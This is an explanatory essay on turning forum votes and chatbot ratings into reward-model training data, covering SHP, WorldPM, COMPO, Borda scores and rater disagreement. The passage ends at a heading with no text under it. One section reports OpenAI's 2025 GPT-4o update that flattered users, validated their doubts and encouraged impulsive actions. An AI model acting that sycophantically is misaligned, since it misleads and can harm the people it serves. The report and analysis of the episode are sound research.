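Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the preference for early comments could just be a preference for high scores. Goyal and colleagues checked this by comparing comments within the same thread while holding score, length, position and several other features constant. Earlier comments were still more likely to appear in the response. Score had the largest effect of any feature compared. An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's rank by score multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88.

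Popular comments may also answer the question better, which the researchers couldn't measure directly. A second test partly addressed this problem. The researchers had based each query on a real post, so they knew of at least one relevant post for each. Reddit Answers found that post for 35.7% of queries from large communities and 42.6% of queries from small ones, and was more likely to find it when it had a high score. In large communities, multiplying a post's score by about 2.7 raised the odds of finding it by 24%. Since all these posts were relevant to their queries, a difference in relevance is a less likely explanation.

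The system was also more likely to quote formal comments and those that told people what to do, and less likely to quote accounts of personal experience. Votes explain part of this difference, because voters also favoured formal comments, but some remained after the researchers accounted for score and position. The responses then lost most of the remaining personal voice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the responses based on them.

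Reddit Answers used especially few contested comments. Only 0.53% of the comments it used had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all the comments collected. The share of comments that Reddit had marked as controversial was about six times as high among unused comments as among used ones. Some contested comments were surely wrong or rude, and leaving those out improves the responses. But a score of zero can also come from an even split, and someone who reads only the response may never learn that half of the voters liked the comment.

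## How forum votes become training data for AI models

Reddit Answers uses votes to choose the text given to a finished model. Developers can also train a model on votes by turning forum scores into pairwise labels. This costs much less than hiring raters because forum users have already cast millions of votes for free.

To turn forum votes into training data, developers usually collect questions with their answers and scores, remove unsuitable material such as deleted posts, pick two answers to the same question that have different scores, and label the higher-scoring one "preferred". The reward model then trains on the question, the two answers and the label, but not on the votes.

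P, Q and R all have a net score of +20, so they give no pairs. If one more person joins camp A and upvotes P, its score rises to +21 and it beats both Q and R. Each win becomes a full-strength majority label, the same as if P had led by 2,000 votes. Q and R are still tied, so they don't form a pair. Nobody compared P with R, and P beats Q even though 40 people downvoted P and nobody downvoted Q.

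Adding up the votes before making labels also affects whose preferences the labels reflect. Suppose a fourth answer, M, is the mirror image of P: 37 of camp B's 40 members upvote it and 57 of camp A's original 60 downvote it, for a net score of −20. If a developer took thousands of pairs like P and M and asked one random person about each, about 40% of the labels would come from camp B. On a forum where both camps vote in full, camp A's answer wins every one of those pairs.

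### Votes as a head start

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used forum votes to prepare reward models for training on scarcer data. They first trained the models on millions of pairs from public websites, then on a few hundred or a few thousand pairs for a particular task, such as choosing the better of two summaries. This first stage let larger models do well with fewer task-specific pairs.

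For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a level:

level = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes got a level of −1. The formula's input is labeled "upvotes", but it was presumably the net score, since a count of upvotes can't be negative. Sampling two answers with different levels from each question gave 5.8 million training pairs.

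On this scale, scores from 11 to 21 are all level 4 and scores from 22 to 44 are all level 5. P's one-vote lead over R therefore produces no label, but a two-vote lead does. A one-vote lead is enough at the bottom of the scale, where scores of 0, 1 and 2 have different levels. Acceptance, which the asker alone decides, adds one level, so an accepted answer at +11 beats an unaccepted one at +21 despite trailing by ten votes.

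For Reddit, they skipped the logarithm and preferred the comment with more upvotes, which gave 1.1 million pairs. They chose subreddits they thought had good data, including changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They describe no correction for posting time on either site. A third set of pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism.

Askell and colleagues then simplified the labels by splitting each ranked pair into two separate training examples, with the winner labeled "good" and the loser "bad". An answer at +20 would be labeled good if it was paired with one at +3, and bad if it was paired with one at +300. Compared with keeping the ranking, this raised accuracy on later tasks by about five percentage points with 500 task-specific pairs, and by two points with 5,000. They suggest that a model has to unlearn part of a detailed ranking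 when the new task ranks things differently. If so, the model benefited from learning a rough distinction between good and bad answers from the forums, but learning the exact order of the votes made it harder to adapt to new tasks.

Votes alone turned out to be a weak guide to other judgments. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. They kept only questions where at least one answer had 30% more votes than another. They trained the model to separate two answers' scores by the base-10 logarithm of their vote ratio. An answer with 200 votes should therefore beat one with 20 by 1 point, while an answer with 22 votes should beat the 20-vote answer by only 0.04.

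On a separate set of human comparisons, the votes-only model picked the preferred answer 51.1% of the time, close to guessing. One likely reason is that nearly every answer on a moderated forum is about the question, so pairs made from votes contain little information about relevance. When Rosset and colleagues added answers to related questions as examples of bad answers, the model became much better at picking answers to the right question, but its accuracy on the human comparisons rose only to 55.7%.

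### Stanford's rule about posting time

The best-known dataset of this kind is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP. Stanford says it contains 385,563 preferences between Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. Most of the subreddits are question forums about subjects such as cooking, law and physics, but 41,646 of the preferences, about 11%, come from changemyview.

SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. A later comment that wins has overcome the early one's advantage in exposure, so readers more probably preferred it. The rule drops E, the early answer with 50 net votes, against L, the later one with 25. If L had reached 51, SHP would have kept the pair and labeled L "preferred". (One numbered rule in the dataset's guide gives the order the other way round, but the introduction and the definitions of the data fields both confirm that the preferred comment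 is the later one.)

This fix is sensible, but it has side effects. The first comment in a thread can never be the preferred one, however good it is, and the last can never be the rejected one. A model trained on SHP doesn't get the posting times, but it could learn to favour wording typical of late comments, such as corrections of earlier ones. Age is also only a rough measure of exposure, since a comment posted two hours later might appear at the busiest time of day.

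SHP also requires both comments in a pair to have a score of at least 2, a filter that affects contested content more directly. Reddit starts each comment at 1, so a score of 2 or more means more upvotes than downvotes. P, Q and R would each have a score of 21 before P's extra upvote, and would pass. M, at −19, can't appear even as the rejected answer. A comment with 50 votes each way has a score of 1 and is also excluded, although a comment with a single upvote and no downvotes passes. "Rejected" in SHP therefore means less popular than another comment that voters also liked on balance. A reward model trained on SHP gets no examples of comments that most voters disliked or that divided them evenly.

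Popularity also affected which discussions the dataset includes. Its creators started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit, searched for similar ones, and kept only posts with a score of at least 10.

They recommend considering the size of the lead. In a test on a cooking forum, they trained a model only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. This improved its accuracy on test pairs with ratios below 3.5. A ratio filter would remove P's narrow win over R, but it would keep a polarised answer that had won by a wide margin because camp A was large.

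Stanford also warns that herding may make the labels differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. The timing rule doesn't solve this, because a lucky first upvote could help a later comment overtake an earlier one.

### Keeping the name of the community

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to keep some of the disagreement by recording which subreddit the votes came from. They collected about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on politics, gender, history, science and finance. They used SHP's timing rule and kept a pair only if the winner had at least twice the loser's score. During training, they put the subreddit's name in front of each question.

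If each camp had its own subreddit and P appeared in both, P would score +54 in camp A's and −34 in camp B's. A model can learn both scores if its input includes the subreddit. Otherwise, it has to average them.

The name raised reward models' accuracy at predicting which comment had won from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics and from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender, but only from 66.1% to 66.2% on science. All the gains are small, but the pattern is what we would expect if the communities differ more in their values than in their views on science.

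The effect on written answers was larger. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two models' answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. For political subreddits, GPT-4 chose the model trained with subreddit names over one trained without them 59.7% of the time. When they gave the model the name of a random political subreddit instead of the right one, its answers beat those written with the right name only 41.2% of the time. Human raters also favoured the model trained with names, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. But the raters were guessing what a community would upvote, and many didn't use it regularly.

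This method recovers differences between subreddits but not within them. Reddit doesn't release individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each community as if all its members had the same preferences. If both camps vote in the same subreddit, camp B's view of P is still lost.

### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

In the largest published experiment, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. The team ranked answers by net votes and counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote, much less than the full level that acceptance added in the 2021 formula. Two answers could form a pair if their scores differed at all.

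They describe many checks, including tests of answer length, topic and vote margin, but no correction for posting time in the main text or appendices. The earlier answer, E, would therefore beat the later one, L, and an outdated answer could beat a newer, correct one.

The conversion rules give different labels for the same votes:

| Conversion rule | P at +21, R at +20 | E at 50, L at 25 |
|---|---|---|
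| Askell and colleagues, Stack Exchange | No pair | E preferred |
| Askell and colleagues, Reddit | P preferred | E preferred |
| Stanford, SHP | P preferred, if P is the later comment | No pair |
| Kumar and colleagues | No pair | No pair |
| Wang and colleagues, WorldPM | P preferred | E preferred |

Before choosing Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites: Stack Exchange, Quora and Reddit. Stack Exchange gave the best results on all five groups of tests. The model trained on it predicted LMArena visitors' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone did as well as pairs from the whole network, at 62.9%, so the model didn't need to see people argue about politics or taste to reach that accuracy.

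The researchers attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. That is plausible, but the sites also differ in subject, writing style and how much early answers benefit from their position. Applying SHP's timing rule to the Reddit pairs would have shown how much of Reddit's poor result came from posting time.

Vote margin hardly mattered on LMArena, where models trained on pairs one or two votes apart predicted 63.1% of choices and those trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart predicted 62.5%. Larger margins helped on one of the other benchmarks and hurt on another. The two teams measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict SHP's advice to prefer large leads. The SHP team used the ratio between scores, and a lead of 11 votes could be 12 against 1 or 511 against 500. They also tested their model on more votes from the same forum,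 while Wang and colleagues tested theirs on other kinds of judgment. Neither team tested contested pairs separately, so neither result shows that a one-vote lead is good evidence about contested content.

### Where more votes stopped helping

Wang and colleagues sorted their tests into three kinds, including adversarial and objective tests. Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but are wrong, incomplete or off topic. On these, models of every size improved steadily as they trained on more pairs. Objective tests have a checkable answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six objective tests, while the smallest model improved on none.

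In subjective tests, a model predicts which answer people or an AI judge preferred. The researchers used choices by LMArena visitors, ratings by NVIDIA's trained annotators, and judgments by GPT-4. Adding training pairs did not steadily improve results on these tests at any model size. The error soon levelled off and sometimes rose.

They suspect that style is the reason. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was correct about 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. It then slowly improved on the cases where voters preferred the shorter answer, becoming less biased towards long ones. Some of the subjective tests reward length and formatting, so a model that stops favoring them would score worse on those tests.

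There is good evidence for part of this. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. But more training data didn't help, which they call an open question. The adjustment made little difference to the results on NVIDIA's ratings, where the error had also levelled off, so length and formatting can't explain much there.

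Disagreement is another possible explanation. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, no model that gives everyone the same prediction can be right more than 60% of the time, however many votes it trains on. Its loss can also rise as it becomes more confident. With this split, the average Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the score gap is 0.405, and rises to 0.927 when the gap is 2. Forum voters may also want different things from the people who made the test labels. Wang and colleagues mention that some people like short answers and others like long ones.

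Their experiment can't separate these explanations. NVIDIA's annotators worked under consensus-based quality control, which counts against the idea that the test raters disagreed with each other. They could still have agreed on a standard that forum voters don't share. Finding out would require collecting several judgments of each test pair and checking whether more training helps only on the pairs where raters agree.

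Another experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on whether contradictory votes are mistakes. They selected Stack Exchange pairs where an existing reward model scored the answer with fewer votes higher. Models trained only on these pairs matched the choices of LMArena visitors about 38% of the time, so reversing the models' choices would have given about 62%. The researchers conclude that developers should treat such contradictions as genuine preferences, not noise. The result doesn't settle the question, because training only on pairs that contradict a reward model would produce a model with reversed preferences even if people had voted at random.

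Even so, the forum pairs were useful preparation. After further training on NVIDIA's data, the largest model predicted LMArena choices with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for a model without the forum stage. Alibaba also tried the forum-trained model in its internal RLHF process, where creative writing scores rose from 73.5 to 78.1 and code scores from 56.6 to 64.5. So votes from programmers and mathematicians can improve a model's writing, although training on those votes alone didn't steadily improve its predictions of subjective choices.

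### Forum votes in 2026

Researchers still train on these datasets. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SHP to train language models and evaluates them with a reward model that Stanford trained partly on SHP. Any bias in the votes could affect both the training and the test. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses only 600 pairs from SHP and notes that the labels come from collective votes, not from people hired to judge.

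Descriptions of the data sometimes omit the timing rule. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains SHP's labels by relative score alone, so a reader would wrongly expect to find E preferred over L. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses SHP's ready-made pairs for Reddit but pairs any two Stack Exchange answers with different scores. A pair like E and L would therefore be included if it came from Stack Exchange but not if it came from Reddit.

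In October, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented a much larger collection in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on Stack Exchange answers and on Reddit jokes and stories, as well as prizes and editors' choices. They also looked for features that predict success without reflecting quality, such as the time of day of a post, and tried to remove their influence.

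Spangher and colleagues then compared models trained directly on the texts and outcomes with models limited to criteria that someone could write down. The gap was largest for community votes, and it tended to grow with the number of people judging. They link this to knowledge that a community shares but can't easily put into words. However, their analysis focuses on what a community has in common and combines personal preference and noise in one leftover term, so it can't show whether an unexplained vote came from a careless reader or from someone with a settled minority view.

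Some researchers apply the same conversion to other public signals. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) turns citation counts into preference pairs. It compares only papers from the same field and year, and labels the one with significantly more citations as preferred. Unlike SHP's rule, this allows the older item to be preferred. Matching by year works less well for recent papers, because a January paper has had up to 11 months longer than a December paper to collect citations.

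### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

Developers with their own chatbots can collect votes directly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

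These ratings come only from the person who asked the question, whereas on a forum other readers can downvote an answer that flatters the asker. ChatGPT users don't see how others rated an answer, so herding isn't a problem, but flattery can go unchecked. If camp A's members like hearing that camp A is right and camp B's members like hearing the opposite, both can give a thumbs-up, and the combined ratings will look like broad approval.

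People can also rate an answer as soon as they read it, before they know whether the advice worked. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and the results, including thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

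It isn't clear how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and said only that each "may have played a part". It hasn't published a version of the update trained without the thumbs data, or said how heavily it weighted the ratings. The episode is good evidence that a model can please users in a short test and still behave badly, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings were the main cause.

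## What a reward model learns when people disagree

People disagree in forum votes, thumbs ratings and paid comparisons, but a reward model trained on any of these gives each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry model links the gap between two answers' scores to the chance that one beats the other in a comparison, and a theorem describes which answers score highest under this model.

The theorem uses the Borda score, the average probability that an answer is preferred to another answer drawn from the same set. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores the model can assign, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

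For example, suppose there is a third answer, S, which is a poorer draft of R. All 60 members of camp A rank the answers P, R, S, and all 40 members of camp B rank them R, S, P.

| Answer | Preferred to P | Preferred to R | Preferred to S | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 2 |
| R | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1 |
| S | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

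R has the highest Borda score, so a reward model trained on soft labels puts R first.

The proof is short. Training moves each score up or down until no small change improves the fit. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this happens when, for every answer y:

average predicted chance that y beats each other answer = Borda score of y

If R has a higher score than P, the model must predict that R is more likely than P to beat S, and more likely than not to beat P. R's average predicted chance of winning is then higher than P's, so its Borda score must be higher too. The same argument works for any two answers in a set of any size.

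The averages match, but the individual predictions can be badly wrong. If we set P's score to 0, the best fit gives R about 0.305 and S about −1.24. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer R to P, but only 40% do. No three scores could match all the comparisons. Matching P's 60% win rate against both R and S would require giving R and S equal scores, but everyone prefers R to S.

### Majority labels can pick a different winner

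A majority label records a 60% win as a 100% win. An answer's average win rate then becomes the share of its contests that it wins by majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on majority labels leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. P wins both its contests, so it now comes first.

(Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the theorem adds a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the gaps finite even with majority labels and doesn't change the order.)

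So the same 100 people's rankings put R first if the developer keeps the shares and P first if the developer keeps only the winners, even though this choice can look like routine data cleaning.

Both rules also lose information when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers P, R, S; R, S, P; and S, P, R. Two thirds of people prefer P to R, two thirds prefer R to S, and two thirds prefer S to P. Every answer has a Borda score of 0.50 and wins one majority contest. The reward model gives all three the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference.

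### Adding a near-copy

If the developer never includes S, P has a Borda score of 0.60 and R has 0.40, so P comes first even with soft labels. Adding S puts R first, though nobody has changed their mind about P and R, because R beats S every time while P beats S only 60% of the time. With three drafts like S instead of one, R's Borda score would rise to 0.85 and P's would stay at 0.60.

This happens only if the copy is clearly worse. If S were identical to R, people would presumably split evenly between them, and R's Borda score would rise only to 0.45, so P would still win.

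Near-copies are common in preference data because a language model often writes the same answer in several slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer based on how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Answers in a crowded region get less weight, so adding another paraphrase has little effect. That guarantee assumes that people split almost evenly between nearly identical answers, which they don't in our example. If P gets half the weight and R and S get a quarter each, R's lead over P shrinks by more than half, but R still wins. Somebody also has to choose how to measure similarity between answers, and the weights depend on that choice.

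A set of candidate answers can also be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, found that the values in 21 language models' English answers matched only 41% of the preferences people expressed in their survey. They tried four ways of steering or training a model towards particular values, such as traditional ones. All four worked poorly with answers sampled in the usual way, even from 21 models, but much better with deliberately varied answers from a single model.

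### How further training enlarges a small gap

When developers use the reward model to train a language model, a small lead can become a large one. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to write P, R or S, and the scores are the ones we found above.

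| β | P | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no further training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | Under 0.1% |

At β = 10, the language model writes R 95% of the time, although 60% of people prefer P to R. If the developer had left S out of the comparisons, P's reward would have been 0.405 higher than R's, and a model that started out equally likely to write either would have written P 98% of the time. Including S, a single poor draft, therefore switches the model from nearly always writing camp A's favourite to nearly always writing camp B's.

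### Does the majority always win?

RLHF is often criticised for favouring the majority. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes it as a kind of averaging that puts majority preferences first and neglects minorities. That is a fair description of majority labels, and of soft labels when there are only two answers. With more than two answers, soft labels don't always favour the majority, as R's win shows. Borda scores favour answers that do reasonably well with everyone, so a compromise can beat the majority's first choice.

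Critics of the Borda rule object to this feature because it can favour bland answers. Suppose we add M, the mirror image of P, so that camp A ranks the answers P, R, S, M and camp B ranks them M, R, S, P. R has a Borda score of 0.67, P has 0.60 and M has 0.40, so R wins although it is nobody's first choice. Whether that is a good result depends on the question. A compromise may be the best answer to a question about a political dispute, but few people who ask for a short story want a compromise between two good ones.

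A large enough camp can still get its way. In the original example, P overtakes R once camp A has more than two thirds of the people. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove a general version for reward models that score sequences of actions. Applied to answers, it guarantees that one group's preferences will determine the entire ranking if the group's share of the data is above:

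(n − 1) ÷ (n + m)

Here n is the number of answers, and m is the smallest number of answers that the group ranks between any two on which people disagree. With three answers and m = 0, the threshold is two thirds. If m stays at 0, the threshold approaches 100% as n grows. A smaller share may be enough in practice, because the theorem gives only the share that guarantees control.

Borda scores also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes answers one point less useful to each of the 80% of students who don't need it and twenty points more useful to each of the other 20%. It adds an average of 3.2 points per student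 but wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it low.

Ranking by Borda score can reward people for lying. If camp A's members pretend to prefer S to R and report P, S, R, the scores become 0.60 for P, 0.50 for S and 0.40 for R. Their favourite, P, then ranks first instead of the compromise, R. This would be difficult for raters who see one pair at a time and don't know how the developer will combine the labels, but an organised group might manage it.

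### Preferences that everyone shares

A reward model can learn what people agree on even when they disagree about most things. Everyone prefers R to S, and the model scores R above S with either kind of label.

Lin and Brown study this for safety. They assume that each person has individual goals but that everyone also assigns the same penalty, K, to every unsafe action. If K is large enough, everyone will prefer any safe sequence of actions to any unsafe one, whatever their individual goals. The condition is:

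K > 2 × L × (largest individual reward or cost for one action)

L is the number of actions in a sequence. Individual goals can make two sequences differ by at most the amount on the right, so the penalty always outweighs them. Lin and Brown prove that a reward model trained on unlimited data will then score every safe sequence above every unsafe one.

They also tested the idea in simulated control tasks. In one, most users wanted a simulated body to stay still and others wanted it to move quickly, but all wanted it to keep out of restricted areas. The larger group supplied ten times as much data as the rest. The reward model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it gave too much reward to the larger group's preferred speed and largely failed to reflect the smaller group's goal.

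Real reward models, however, can't set each answer's score independently, because they calculate all their scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when everybody agrees which is better. The proof covers models that score an answer by adding up weighted features, and later work extends it to more complex models. One set of weights has to fit every comparison, and the weights that fit most of them best may get a unanimous one wrong, though the proof doesn't show how often this happens. Lin and Brown's guarantee therefore needs a reward model flexible enough to avoid the problem.

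The condition is also hard to meet with language models. Few people would accept a response that explains how to build a weapon, however helpful it was, but many would accept a little rudeness for a better answer. A reward model may be less likely to learn milder shared dislikes, such as a dislike of rudeness.

### Do reward scores show which pairs people dispute?

The Borda theorem describes an ideal reward model with unlimited data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested real ones in *Diverging Preferences*. They released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had been available only in combined form. After they set aside pairs on which no rater had a strong preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

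For each dataset, the researchers trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual label. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. For each pair of answers, the researchers then measured the probability of winning that each reward model gave to the answer it scored higher. A model that recognised disputes would give probabilities near 0.5 on disputed pairs.

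| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The models separated the two responses in disputed pairs about as sharply as in agreed ones. In MultiPref they were slightly more confident when raters strongly disagreed, but only 74 pairs had strong disagreement, too few to draw much from the difference. Training on every label made the models less confident on agreed pairs as well as disputed ones.

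The researchers also checked whether a small gap between two scores indicated disagreement, and found that the gap did not help identify disputes. On their measure, a perfect indicator gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public reward models got 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

In theory, individual labels should produce a smaller gap for a 60 to 40 split than for a unanimous choice. These results may differ from that prediction because the models were tested on new pairs. To give disputed pairs a smaller gap, a model would have to predict from the text alone which pairs would divide people, and the roughly 10,000 training pairs in each dataset may be too few to learn that.

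*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores, which is also how it represents two nearly equal answers. This holds even if the model has learned exactly how much people disagree. The paper tests a model that estimates disagreement separately, on the same two datasets and two newer ones.

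Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined weren't about politics or morals. When they read samples, they found that length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Their result is good evidence that reward scores can hide disagreement, but it doesn't show how the models would handle a disagreement over immigration.

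### Is it better to train only on pairs people agree about?

An older experiment on summaries suggests that the best reward model does not come from the pairs with the highest agreement, although a developer might expect it to if disagreement were only noise. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) took comparisons between two summaries of the same post and made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement between raters, one the lowest, one a deliberate mixture, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 pairs.

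The mixed set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, for instance because the other is ungrammatical. A model trained only on high-agreement pairs doesn't learn finer distinctions.

They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

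| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High-agreement data was best for learning whether a summary was factually consistent, while the mixed set was best for coherence and relevance. This fits the idea that raters' agreement is a better guide when there is a fact to check. But choosing a good summary seldom depends on values, so the close calls in this experiment are weak evidence about contested content.

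In a more relevant test in 2025, Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts on gender-related subjects. Each person rated five replies on toxicity and other qualities, using a five-point scale. When several people rated the same reply, their scores differed about 85% of the time. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five different ways and used them to train seven language models without a separate reward model.

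| How they combined the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. Their results are evidence against discarding disputed items, but the amount of training data is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. If raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, the full-agreement set had only about 15% of them, so models trained on that set saw far fewer examples. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many examples as using one rating per reply.

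Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping all of them, even though it doesn't preserve minority views. An average of 2, 3 and 5 still keeps some information about how toxic people found the reply, so the benefit may have come from keeping the strength of the ratings. Lower toxicity, which the researchers measured with another language model, also doesn't show that the trained models represented both sides of a dispute, because both camps might share that goal.

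### Tests on political and moral content

Ali and colleagues also compared models trained on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, a small but statistically significant difference. In the ratings themselves, however, conservatives found the same replies more emotionally aware than liberals did.

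Liberals also disagreed among themselves about toxicity, though, and so did conservatives. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33. Knowing someone's politics would help only a little in predicting how they rated a particular reply.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for political leanings in seven public reward models. Elle had the models score each possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with the percentages of people who chose each answer. The survey data covered 493 questions and 60 social groups.

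How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But when groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was especially consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but barely consistent for US citizenship (0.05). On average, the models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less closely matched people with more extreme political views.

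This doesn't necessarily mean the models favour Southerners' opinions. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the conversion produces nearly equal percentages, which best match the groups most divided among themselves. People with extreme views tend to agree with each other on political questions, so they would look poorly represented. The models are also old, and most date from 2023.

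Reward models do better on moral questions with a widely accepted answer. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and examined five closely. One test gave the models a situation and two actions, one that followed a social norm and one that broke it. The five models preferred the one that followed the norm in 88% to 95% of cases, although the prompt never stated the norm.

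Results on a second set of moral questions depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. One model chose the acceptable action in 39% of everyday moral cases with one prompt and in 99.6% with another. Low accuracy on moral questions may therefore reflect the test more than the model's training.

In the same study, opposite results cancelled out, much as upvotes and downvotes do in a net score. The leading models tended to prefer answers that went against racial and religious stereotypes, but also answers that fitted stereotypes about gender and occupation. The average of these preferences was near zero, which made the models look neutral.

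A reward model's score on contested content depends partly on the raters' judgment and partly on the text the model learned from in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on the same preference data but started from different language models, Llama and Gemma. The resulting reward models had different value biases, which the paper traced back to the original language models.

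Later training can also shift a model's politics a long way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put policy questions from a US election survey to three language models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. All three were near the political centre before it and close to the position of strong Democrats afterwards. But this training included examples of good answers and of requests to refuse as well as preference data, and the comparison can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show who the raters were or which answers they could choose from. The result therefore doesn't settle whether Borda scores favour the centre, as one might expect of a compromise.

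### How much of the disagreement is noise?

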